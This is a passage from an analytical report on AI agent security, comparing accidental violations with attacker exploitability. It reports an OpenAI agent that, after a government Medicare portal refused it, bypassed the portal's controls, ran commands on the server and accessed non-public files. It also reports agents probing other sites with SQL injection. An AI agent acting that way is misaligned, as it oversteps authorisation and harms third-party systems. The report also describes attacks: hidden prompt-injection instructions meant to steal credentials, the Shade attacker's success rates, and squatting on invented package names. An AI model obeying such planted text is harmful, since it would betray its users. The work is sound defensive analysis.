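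These numbers come from small samples and, for GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Wang also set the models to choose the most likely output at each step, so eight runs of one attack may be little more than the same run repeated. The zeros for Claude are also weaker evidence than they look because Wang's attacks were plain, undisguised instructions.

### How much depends on the attacker

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and performance report for Claude Sonnet 4.6, shows a better attacker succeeding against the older Sonnet 4.5, which resisted attack in all 80 of its runs in the table above. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. When Sonnet 4.5 worked on coding tasks with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time, and Shade achieved 70.0% of its goals when it had 200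 attempts at each. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the figures were 41.8% and 92.9%. The tasks differed from Wang's, so the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a later test that ran two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding cases, with 200 attempts per case. Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning on and without the extra filter that checks tool results for planted instructions.

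| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 looked safer than either Fable model against the earlier attacker, but it was the easiest of the four models to attack with the stronger one. So how agents rank by exploitability can depend on the attacker, just as OverEager-Bench and SNARE ranked the same products differently on accidental violations. Anyone comparing an exploitability ranking with an accident ranking has to choose both an attacker and an accident test.

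These rates may not belong to the models named in the table. Anthropic reroutes some requests to the older Opus 4.8 when a filter suspects misuse for hacking. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Against the stronger attacker, it answered about 64%, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Customers would still be exposed, because their requests would take the same route, but the 56.87% rate is weak evidence of how easily Fable 5.1 can be misled.

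These attackers also knew a lot about their targets, because Gray Swan trained both versions of Shade on the same cases used in the test. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up. The firm's email agent would probably face a less well-informed attacker, so the rates in the table are likely to be too high for it. Fixed collections of old attacks give rates that are too low, because nobody has adapted them to the model under test.

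The measured success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. In a month-long public competition, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or roughly 3%, succeeded. The researchers then built a benchmark from the competition data, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. The 3% includes everything contestants tried while learning what worked, so an attacker who could start from the best attacks would succeed much more often.

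The competition's results for particular models are now out of date, but two of its other findings bear on how to measure exploitability. Successful attacks often transferred between models, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model that already works on another. Zou and colleagues also found little correlation between an agent's robustness and its model's capability, size or computing budget. Bazinska and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about size but found that reasoning helped.

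### Trying again

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each try works with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are also independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 8%, this gives the attacker a 57% chance of at least one success in 10 tries. With 200 tries, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 17 million.

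Sonnet 4.6 had almost exactly this rate per attempt. Anthropic reports that in the computer-use test, with extended reasoning and safeguards on, Shade succeeded 8.0% of the time with a single attempt and achieved 50.0% of its goals with 200 attempts per goal. Under the formula, the success rate would pass 50% on the ninth attempt. Shade could learn from its failures, which should have pushed the result above the formula's prediction.

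The most likely explanation is that the tries were not independent, because attacks worked easily in some situations and hardly at all in others. Suppose attacks never work in half the situations and work on 16% of tries in the other half. The average success rate per try is still 8%. After 10 tries, the attacker has succeeded in about 41% of situations, and after 200 tries in 50%, which more tries cannot raise. Each failure also makes it more likely that the attacker is in a situation where attacks never work. After ten failures in a row, the chance that the next try works has dropped from 8% to about 2.4%.

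For n situations with different chances of success, p₁ to pₙ, the calculation has to be done separately for each and then averaged:

average chance = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

As long as each situation's chance stays fixed, this average cannot exceed the simple formula's value for the average p. A second success in the same situation raises the success rate per attempt but not the number of situations with at least one success.

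The card for Fable 5.1 gives both numbers for newer models, over 14 computer-use cases with 200 attempts each. The third column of the table shows how many cases the simple formula predicts the attacker would break. All results were measured with reasoning and without the extra filter.

| Model | Successful attempts | Cases predicted | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2.50% | 13.9 | 6 |
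| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 13.9 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4.2 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 1.9 | 2 |

All five successes against Opus 5 came in a single case. That is much more useful to someone securing an agent than the 0.18% rate, because there is one situation to fix. Fable 5.1 matches the formula, but with only two successes in 2,800 attempts, the match means little. The formula is also reasonably accurate at low rates over a few attempts. On a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its public competitions, Anthropic reports success rates for Opus 5 of 0.4% after one attempt and 3.6% after ten, while the formula predicts 3.9% after ten.

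With so few cases, small differences don't mean much. After 200 attempts, Sonnet 4.6 appeared to do worse with safeguards (50.0%) than without them (42.9%). The percentages in that test are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the difference is probably a single goal.

Cases that one attacker fails to break may also be exploitable by a stronger one. In the coding test, the earlier version of Shade broke 7 of the 40 cases against Sonnet 5, and the stronger version broke 36, including most of those the earlier version had failed to break. If successes level off after 200 attempts, the attacker may have no new methods left to try.

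### When an attack is worth trying

Whether a success rate is "often enough" depends on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. At a success rate of 0.1%, this would yield one victim on average, at almost no cost. If the agents all ran the same model, their outcomes would be strongly correlated, so the attacker might well get many victims or none.

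Someone who wants to get into one particular firm has a harder time, because repeated attempts may be noticed. Suppose the operator detects each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out. If the tries are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 8%, an operator who catches 1% of the attacker's failed attempts stops the attacker only about 10% of the time, while catching 20% raises that to about 70% without any change to the model. Detection also depends on what the operator checks. In Wang's successful memory attacks, the agent sent the proper report to the proper person before sending a second one to the attacker, so an operator who checked only that the report had arrived would have missed the attack.

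The success rate per attempt and the number of cases broken can lead to different decisions about filters. With Anthropic's extra filter on, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 18.21% of attempts instead of 90.93%, but it still broke all 40 coding cases. The filter would help a good deal against an attacker who gets one try, but much less against one who can keep trying unnoticed.

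None of these rates measures how much an attacker gains. A tester chooses which action counts as a success, and an action that is easy to check automatically may be worthless to a criminal. In a browser test of 110 cases, attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards succeeded in 10, and Anthropic's staff judged every successful attack to be in a low-severity scenario. A bank might worry more about an agent that was successfully attacked in only one case, if that attack made it transfer money.

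## The argument from an accident to an attack

An accident log records what an agent did when nobody was trying to make it misbehave. To treat an entry in the log as a warning about attackers, an engineer has to argue as follows:

1. The agent did something forbidden, so no enforced rule stopped it.
2. An outsider could supply the trigger.
3. The outsider could make the violation happen reliably.
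4. The result would serve the outsider.

If all four premises are true, the accident shows a path that an attacker could use. The premises closely follow the conditions of reach, steering, frequency and gain. The accident helps mainly with steering, because it provides one trigger that has already worked. An agent's settings show what it can do, but not which words or files would lead it to do something forbidden.

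Suppose the firm's email agent sends the minutes to everyone on a meeting's invitation list, including a customer, despite its written rule. Nothing blocked the message, so an outsider who got onto the list would have received it too. Colleagues ask for minutes after most meetings, so the mistake would probably recur, and a competitor might want to read the minutes. The argument looks sound here, but any of its steps can fail.

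### What an accident proves about the rules

When a rule is enforced, a call that would break it fails. So an accidental violation nearly always means that the rule was stated but not enforced, or that the enforcement had a gap, such as blocking a file but still letting a shell command read it.

An attacker can usually use the same gap, because the computer applies the same permissions whatever the agent's reason for acting. If the agent can read a password file by mistake, it can also read the file on an attacker's instructions. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent issues on GitHub. One issue contains hidden instructions to read a file of cloud passwords, send it to an outside server and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's access, so each step is an ordinary local action, and the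 log shows a series of seemingly legitimate tool calls.

Some enforced rules do treat accidents and attacks differently. Palumbo and colleagues' rules tracked where each piece of data came from. A firm could similarly set its mail server to accept the agent's outgoing messages only if the agent hasn't read any outside text in that session. The agent could still misaddress the minutes by accident, but the server would reject the same message if a stranger's email had prompted it. The accident would then show only what the agent can do in sessions where it hasn't read outside text.

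The settings may also have changed since the accident, or the accident may have happened in a test with the safeguards switched off. An engineer can check this quickly by repeating the forbidden call by hand with the agent's current permissions.

Apart from these exceptions, the first premise holds for almost every accident. That makes it little help in choosing which accidents to investigate.

### Who could supply the trigger

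Natanzi and Tang classify attackers by what they can access. Their "external-content adversary" controls material that the system may later retrieve or summarise, such as web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories. Insiders can reach prompts and logs, and supply-chain attackers can tamper with packages or plug-ins. An engineer can therefore trace each accident's trigger to its source and ask which of these attackers could also write there. The table shows the results for four accidents from earlier sections.

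| Accident | Trigger | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tidying a folder deletes the only copy of live passwords | The user's casual request | The user |
| An agent tries to delete a file named "~" and erases the home directory | The file's name | Anyone who can get a file into the folder |
| A browsing agent emails a site's owner after a "not found" message | The error page | Whoever runs the site |
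| An agent pastes internal risk flags into its reply about a refund | The refund request | Any customer |

Nothing prevented the forbidden action in any of the four cases, so the first premise doesn't distinguish them. They differ in who could supply the trigger. By that measure, the refund case belongs near the top of the list, because any customer can write in, and the tidied folder belongs near the bottom.

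A large group of known accidents also moves down the list because their triggers are in the user's own instruction, where an outsider normally can't write. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* introduces AutoElicit, a program that searches for innocent instructions that lead agents to do harm. For each starting point, a language model takes an ordinary task from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer work, and proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during it and a small change to the instruction that might cause that harm. The program then runs the agent and rewords the instruction based on what happened. The paper reports 361 starting points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the search led to harm from up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications.

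Tracing an accident's trigger can overestimate or underestimate what an attacker can exploit. An outsider may deliver the same words through a different channel and still fail. In Wang's trials, for example, DeepSeek Chat obeyed instructions planted in tool results but not those planted in the agent's memory. The engineer therefore has to replay the trigger through a channel an outsider could use.

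An outsider who can't supply the original trigger may also find another one. For example, they can't ask the agent to tidy a folder, but they might be able to add a note to the project saying that old settings files are safe to delete. Tracing triggers is therefore a good way to decide which accidents to test first, but it doesn't show that the rest are harmless.

### Whether accidents and attacks share a weakness

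The argument assumes that an attacker could exploit the same weakness that caused the accident. Natanzi and Tang group accidents and attacks together by defining a vulnerability as a weakness that can be "exploited or accidentally triggered". They trace vulnerabilities to failures in how a system handles information, privileges, stored state and the origin of text. An agent with too much access is dangerous whether an accident or an attack triggers the failure. But their definition requires only one of the two, so a weakness that only the user's own phrasing can trigger would count as a vulnerability even if no attacker could use it.

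*Overeager Coding Agents* appears to take the opposite view. It describes overstepping on harmless tasks as an authorization problem and lists prompt injection among several "orthogonal scopes". The researchers separate the two because injection tests rely on hostile input and so can't detect an agent that misjudges the scope of an innocent request. This is a good reason to test them separately, but it doesn't show that they have separate causes. The benchmark's formula for an overeager action has no term for what caused the action, so deleting a file on a stranger's orders could satisfy it too. The researchers also based their categories partly on security catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems.

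*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, falls between these positions. It classifies each failure by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The sources of risk include planted instructions as well as innocent ones, such as outdated information and the agent's own faulty reasoning. A separate list covers the ways of failing, such as acting without confirmation or trusting a tool's output too much. The researchers object to treating "prompt injection" and "unauthorized access" as parallel categories, because injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access is a result.

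In these terms, someone who argues from an accident to an attack assumes that the source can change from innocent to hostile while the failure stays the same. *AgentDoG* lets us state this assumption clearly, but a classification can't show how often it holds, because two labels that are compatible in principle may rarely occur together in practice.

The case that accidents and attacks share a weakness is strongest for permissions. An agent with permission to delete a live database can do so whether it is confused or hijacked. The case is weaker for the model's judgement, because misjudging what a user wants is a different error from obeying an attacker, and training might fix one without fixing the other.

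### Reliability and invented package names

An accident that happened once in ten thousand jobs would be of little use to an attacker who gets only a few tries. But an attacker can benefit from a rare error without causing it, as one well-studied mistake shows.

Programmers rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have posted in public registries such as Python's PyPI. Code models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails, and the programmer or agent tries something else. But an attacker can register the invented name and post malicious code under it. The next agent to make the same mistake will install the attacker's code.

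The attacker doesn't need to supply the question that led to the mistake, only the package that the mistake points to. This is a looser version of the second premise, and it puts most of the burden on the third. If a model invents a different name each time, the attacker has nothing useful to register. For a single invented name,

expected installations = N × r × c

N is the number of times people ask a relevant question, r is the share of answers that recommend this name, and c is the share of those recommendations that someone installs without checking. If people ask 10,000 relevant questions a month, 0.5% of the answers recommend the name, and 10% of those recommendations are installed unchecked, the attacker can expect five victims a month. Even if the model invents packages in a quarter of its answers, the attacker can exploit only the names that recur.

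*We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues (2025) was an early large study of these inventions. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), they tested 16 models with about 40,000 programming questions and collected over a million package recommendations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that they found the invention rate depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

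More recently, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that, without any defence, 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended didn't exist. The rate would have been 32.3% if the paper had also counted modules that are missing from the registry because they come with Python itself. The average is probably too high for the much larger models behind today's leading coding agents, because the eight included very small ones. One with about 1.5 billion parameters invented almost half of the packages it recommended.

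When the same researchers made the models always choose the most likely next piece of text, 19.3% of the Python packages were still invented. In this mode, a model should give the same answer whenever it gets exactly the same question. An attacker with access to the model could therefore learn some of the names in advance by asking likely questions. *PackMonitor* describes a similar method, in which attackers query popular models at scale, collect the names the models invent most often and register those first. Real users word their questions differently and most products add some randomness, so the attacker would still have to find names that the model invents despite both.

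A failed installation protects an agent only until an attacker registers the package name it invented. Before then, the agent can see the failure and look for the right package, which might make it seem safer than a programmer who copies commands from a chat. After that, the installation succeeds, and so does a check that the package exists. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) accounts for this by also counting a package as invented if someone registered it after the model's training data ended. It also separates "natural" inventions from those induced by a leading question, such as a request for code that uses a fictional package. Only the natural ones are accidents in the sense used here.

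Even among invented package names, an attacker can claim only some. Packages for the language Go usually have web addresses as names, and *Secure or Suspect* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses its models generated didn't exist. If the account name in an invented address is free, anyone can register it and create the package, but only the owner of an existing account can add a package to it. Even if models invent two names equally often, an attacker may be able to use only one of them.

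There is also evidence that other accidents recur across agents. AutoElicit checked 117 of its successful rewordings by hand and found that they consistently caused unintended behaviour in a range of other leading agents. An attacker could therefore look for a trigger on one agent and use it on another. But the attacker would still need a way to deliver it, and these triggers only work as part of the user's request.

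### What the outsider would gain

An accident may show that an agent sent some file to a wrong address, but a thief needs it to send a particular file to the thief's own address. The agent's permissions often allow both, since an email tool usually accepts any address. The model might still treat them differently, for example by sending minutes to a customer who attended the meeting but refusing to send the payroll to a stranger.

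The outsider could sometimes wait for the mistake instead of directing it, as with package names. Some agents in the Singaporean and Korean test guessed email addresses. If an agent guessed an address at a domain that nobody owned, an outsider could buy the domain and receive the next message sent there. The outsider would gain nothing if the address was at a real company.

The harm an accident causes is a poor guide to how useful it would be to an attacker. The ten categories of harm in *AgentDoG*, from financial loss to wasted time, describe what the victims lose and not who might benefit. An agent that deletes a project causes obvious damage, but only a saboteur would want to repeat the deletion. An agent that reads a password file it didn't need, and then does nothing with it, hasn't harmed anyone yet, though it has completed the first half of the theft that Chen and colleagues describe.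 An engineer who sorted accidents by damage would probably overlook this one.

### When an accident leaves an opening behind

In the cases described so far, an attacker has to act through the agent or wait for it to repeat a mistake. An accident can also weaken a system in a way that an attacker can exploit without the agent doing anything more.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* gives an example involving SSH, a program for logging in to a machine over a network. SSH can require a cryptographic key, which is practically impossible to guess, or accept a password. A user asked an agent to create one account with restricted access. A slight ambiguity in the request led the agent to turn on password login for the whole machine.

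Anyone who could connect to such a machine could then try to guess the password of any account that had one. Success would depend on whether the machine is reachable from outside and whether somebody chose a weak password. The agent's susceptibility to prompt injection doesn't matter, and neither does the source of the trigger, which in this case was the user's own wording. An engineer who kept only the accidents whose triggers an outsider could supply would discard this one, even though it may have created the easiest way in.

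These accidents also need a different remedy. A clearer prompt might stop the agent from repeating the mistake, but password login would stay on until someone turned it off. If accidents of this kind happen at a steady rate,

average number of openings = new openings per week × average weeks until someone closes them

If an agent accidentally creates one opening every four weeks and each lasts twelve weeks, three are open at any time on average. Closing each one after six weeks would reduce exposure as much as halving the number of accidents. A count of accidents doesn't include how long the openings last, so two firms with the same count could differ greatly in exposure.

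### The Medicare portal

An accident can also reveal a weakness that already existed, sometimes in someone else's system. This happened in June 2026 to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then turned to the Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent bypassed its controls.

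The best description of the weakness comes from an email, quoted by Information Age, that OpenAI sent in September to Services Australia, which runs the portal. OpenAI wrote that the portal's public reporting page passed visitors' commands to the server, which ran them without requiring a login. The model used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file and read it back. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The description resembles an injection flaw, in which a server runs a visitor's text as a command, but OpenAI didn't name the exact technique in the email.

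Before these details became public, some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the site sent visitors to a guest page that required no login. On this account, the agent might just have gone where the site sent it, and the files it wrote might have been chart images, which the portal had long generated whenever someone asked for a chart.

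The guest page fits OpenAI's statement that the agent needed no password. But routine chart images don't explain a test file that the agent created and read back, and a guest page for statistics shouldn't let visitors run instructions on the server. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also apologised and accepted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. Most likely, the agent got in through a page that was open to everyone and then did something that the page should not have allowed.

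It is less clear how much the agent accessed. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials, but the iTnews headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts it on credentials. The Hacker News describes the non-public data as not particularly sensitive and adds that the government has since published it.

This accident was unusually good evidence of a weakness. An attacker wouldn't have had to trick OpenAI's agent, because anyone could have sent the same instructions directly to the portal. The attack would probably have worked reliably too, since a flaw in ordinary software usually responds the same way each time. US officials have also taken seriously the weaknesses that agents exploit. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, reported that the American cybersecurity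 agency CISA had added flaws exploited by OpenAI agents to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

The Medicare case was probably not an isolated incident. Martin reports that the research lab Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to attempts on three other data sites in May and June. The agents used standard attack techniques, including SQL injection, while doing routine data retrieval. An agent that responds to a refusal by probing for a way around it is doing much of what an attacker does, so it can find the same vulnerabilities.

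Still, such accidents reveal weaknesses haphazardly. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and its agents probed only the sites their tasks led them to. An equally weak portal with less interesting data might never have been found.

The accident also gave the portal's owner very little warning. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, and the agency noticed the message a day later. Twelve weeks had passed since the breach, and if an attacker had found the same flaw in that time, the agency wouldn't have known about it. The prime minister's office and several security bodies didn't learn of the incident until nine days after the email. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber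 incident* found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious activity but weren't designed for incidents like this one.

Retraining OpenAI's agent would not have fixed the portal. By 24 September the site was offline and its data had moved to other platforms. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reported that the government would also retire other vulnerable systems sooner.

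## What software crashes, image classifiers and Go programs showed

Researchers were comparing accidents with attacks years before anyone deployed AI agents. In ordinary software, they compared bugs and crashes with security flaws that developers had to fix. In machine learning, they compared a system's errors on random or everyday input with its errors on input that an adversary had chosen. They found a link in some of this work, but its strength depended heavily on what they counted.

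### Counting bugs in Chromium

In *Do bugs foreshadow vulnerabilities?* (2015), Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They collected 374,686 entries from its bug tracker and 703 vulnerabilities, and traced each vulnerability to the code change that fixed it. The bug entries included feature requests and other tasks, so there were fewer actual faults.

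The researchers took five releases, about a year apart, from 2010 to 2014. For each source file, they counted the bugs from the year before the release that had led developers to change the file. They also checked whether developers had to change the file to fix a vulnerability reported in the year after the release.

In all five releases, the files that turned out to be vulnerable typically had more bugs than other files, but the difference was small. The bug counts of the two groups overlapped by 71% to 89%. Many files with a long history of bugs had no known vulnerability, and many vulnerable files had few bugs in their history.

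Bug counts also added little to a much simpler measure, the length of the file. Camilo and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted vulnerabilities from length alone, then tried adding bug counts. Given a random vulnerable file and another random file from the last release, the model rated the vulnerable one as riskier 66.5% of the time, with or without bug counts. Adding only the bugs labelled as security problems raised this to 75.3%, although the researchers note some overlap between those bugs and the vulnerabilities. A count of an agent's violations might likewise be more useful if it covered only certain kinds, such as those involving credentials.

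Camilo and colleagues also considered a security audit with time to review only 20 files. The 20 files with the most bugs per line would have contained at most 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, while the best possible choice of 20 would have contained 12% on average. In all five releases, the 20 files with the most bugs per line included none of the 20 with the most vulnerabilities per line.

That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The analysis covered about 2,300 to 8,500 files per release, so two random lists of 20 files from each release would share, on average, less than one file in total across all five releases. Even if the files densest in bugs were twice as likely as others to be on the second list, finding no overlap would not be surprising.

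The lift (how many times denser the weaknesses are in the flagged part than in the whole) also depends on which files are included. In the January 2011 release, the buggiest 30% of files held 60% of the vulnerabilities, a lift of 2. But the researchers had first removed every file with neither a bug nor a vulnerability, leaving 4,760 of 17,005. If the 30% refers to the remaining files, as the order of the steps implies, it comes to 1,428 files, or 8.4% of the original total, and the lift is about 7. An engineer in 2011 would have had to start from all 17,005 files, because nobody knew which would turn out to be vulnerable. Bug counts may therefore have narrowed a search better than the study's conclusion suggests.

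### Where Windows and Firefox crashed

When a program crashes, the computer can save a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and shows which one called which. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015), Theisen, Herzig and colleagues used these records to estimate the attack surface of Windows 8. They flagged every binary (a compiled program file) that appeared in at least one crash not caused by faulty hardware, then checked how many of the known vulnerabilities were in the flagged binaries. Theisen's *Automated Attack Surface Approximation*, published the same year, reported a similar test on the source files of the Firefox browser.

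| Warning sign | Share of code flagged | Share of known vulnerabilities (recall) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 8: crashes in ordinary programs | 40.2% | 66.7% | 1.7 |
| Windows 8: crashes in the kernel, the system's core | 7.1% | 40.6% | 5.7 |
| Windows 8: either of these | 48.4% | 94.6% | 2.0 |
| Windows 8: crashes from fuzzing | 0.9% | 14.9% | 17 |
| Firefox: at least 1 crash | 8.4% | 72.1% | 9 |
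| Firefox: at least 10 crashes | 4.5% | 61.1% | 14 |
| Firefox: at least 140 crashes | 1.6% | 41.4% | 25 |

(One of the Windows figures must be slightly off, because the combined share of binaries is larger than the sum of its two parts.)

A lift of 2 is close to the maximum for a sign that flags 48.4% of the code, because the lift would have been only 2.07 if the flagged code had held every vulnerability. The more useful finding is that the other half of Windows held just 5.4% of the known vulnerabilities, so a security team short of time could leave that half until last.

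Fuzzing means feeding a program random or deliberately malformed input to see whether it misbehaves. It crashed only 32 Windows binaries, but these held 14.9% of the vulnerabilities. The lift of 17 may be partly circular, because Microsoft's security testers used fuzzing to look for vulnerabilities, and any they found this way would have joined the list of known ones. Fuzzing also missed 85% of the vulnerabilities, and those it located were all in binaries that had also crashed for ordinary users.

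These figures cover only known vulnerabilities. Theisen points out that attackers already use stack traces to decide where to probe, and if defenders do the same, weaknesses in code that rarely crashes will tend to go unfound. The true recall could therefore be lower than the table shows.

Knowing that a binary has crashed also doesn't identify which of its code is vulnerable, because a single binary can contain hundreds of source files. Theisen and colleagues trained a model to predict which binaries were vulnerable from measurements such as their size, complexity and recent changes. Restricting the model to binaries that had crashed raised its recall, the share of vulnerable binaries it found, from 7% to only 10%.

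### Why a location can succeed where a count fails

The Chromium study counted the bug fixes developers made to each file. A fix usually removed the fault, and the count doesn't show whether an outsider's data ever reached the file. A stack trace shows the route through the code that led to a crash, including functions that worked properly. If a user's activity can send data along that route, an attacker might be able to do the same, so any weak function on it is worth checking, even if it had nothing to do with the crash.

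The Chromium data somewhat support this explanation. One model used each file's length and its bugs labelled as crashes, compatibility problems or regressions (features that stopped working). In the last release, it identified the riskier file 65.9% of the time, slightly less often than length alone did. So crashes did not improve the predictions when the researchers assigned them to the file that developers had repaired.

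Counts can still be useful, depending on what is counted. In Firefox, the count was the number of crashes during real use that involved a particular file. Raising the threshold from one crash to 140 increased the lift from 9 to 25, though recall fell from 72.1% to 41.4%.

Crash locations probably have a smaller advantage over bug counts than the headline figures suggest. By the recalculation above, the buggiest 8.4% of Chromium's files held 60% of its vulnerabilities. In Firefox, the 8.4% of files that had appeared in a crash held 72.1%. The remaining gap could have many causes, because the figures come from different browsers and periods, and none of these studies tested both measures on the same code.

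For the small firm's email agent, the total number of violations is like a bug count, while a log of everything the agent read and every tool it used before each violation is more like a stack trace. When the agent sends the minutes to a customer on the invitation list, such a log would show that text from an invitation can influence outgoing mail. An attacker might use the same route to steal something else.

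### Random noise and the nearest error

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "dog" or "submarine" to pictures. It can make mistakes when a picture contains random noise, such as that from a cheap camera, or when an attacker alters the picture on purpose. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, derived a formula that connects the two kinds of mistake.

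An image classifier receives a picture as a list of n numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. Suppose someone makes noisy copies of a picture that the classifier labels correctly, adding to each number an independent random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. The accidents are the copies that the classifier gets wrong, and m is their share of all the noisy copies.

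An attacker looks for the smallest change to a picture that causes an error. The size of that change, d, is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. The smaller d is, the easier the attack is to hide.

Now suppose the boundary between correct and incorrect labels is flat, like a wall. Only movement toward the wall matters. In that one direction, the noise is a single normal random number with standard deviation s, no matter how many numbers the picture contains. The classifier makes an error when the noise carries the picture at least a distance d toward the wall, so

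m = Φ(−d / s)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and it is negative whenever m is below one half, so d is positive.

The noise moves the picture much farther than d. It changes each of the picture's n numbers a little, so its typical length is s × √n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so a typical noise vector has a length of about 388 × s. The table compares this length with the distance to the nearest error.

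| Error rate under noise (m) | Distance to the nearest error (d) | Typical noise length divided by d |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28s | 303 |
| 1% | 2.33s | 167 |
| 0.01% | 3.72s | 104 |
| One in a million | 4.75s | 82 |

Cutting an image classifier's error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles how much an attacker has to change an image to cause an error. Almost all of the random noise is in directions that don't affect the classifier's answer, while the attacker puts the whole change into the direction that does.

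Real classifiers don't have perfectly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula described several of them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction.

For one photograph of a panda, the formula was a good guide to how easily an attack could cause one particular mistake, but a poor guide to the classifier's worst weakness. At a noise level of 0.08, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle error.

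A theorem about the normal distribution extends the result to boundaries of any shape. For a given m below one half, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy picture as far as possible from an error. So whatever the classifier, at least half of the noisy pictures are within −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. This proves that a certain rate of accidents guarantees nearby attacks, though only for the noisy copies and not for the original picture.

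Ford and colleagues also found that training a classifier on attacks usually made it better at handling random noise, and training it on noise made it somewhat harder to attack. They recommended testing any proposed defence on noise as well. Several published defences had made errors harder for standard attacks to find without removing them. None of them improved accuracy under noise, so a simple test for accidental errors would have raised doubts about them all.

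However, the relationship held only for some kinds of accident. On pictures with severely altered contrast, a classifier trained against attacks was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. On handwritten digits with random noise, a classifier trained against attacks was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. Someone who chose the digit classifier that made fewer errors under noise would have picked the one that was easier to attack with small changes.

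*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial input.

### Why the formula does not carry over to text

The formula requires inputs that can change by tiny amounts in any direction. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but an email can't contain a word partway between "archive" and "delete". A model converts words into numbers internally, but an outsider can choose only the words and so can't produce most of the numbers in between.

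The formula also assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes a little. This holds when a little noise is added to a picture of a panda, but not when someone adds the word "not" to a request, because the agent should then do something different.

An agent's accidents don't resemble noise around a single input either, because they come from whatever jobs its users give it. Finally, a person who plants instructions in a web page doesn't need to stay close to a normal page and can write anything that the agent might obey. The distance d measures how well an attack can hide in a picture, but the need to hide may not limit someone attacking an agent.

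The difference between sampling inputs and choosing them does carry over to agents. If an agent's accident rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, its users run into bad inputs less often, but an attacker may find those inputs as easily as before.

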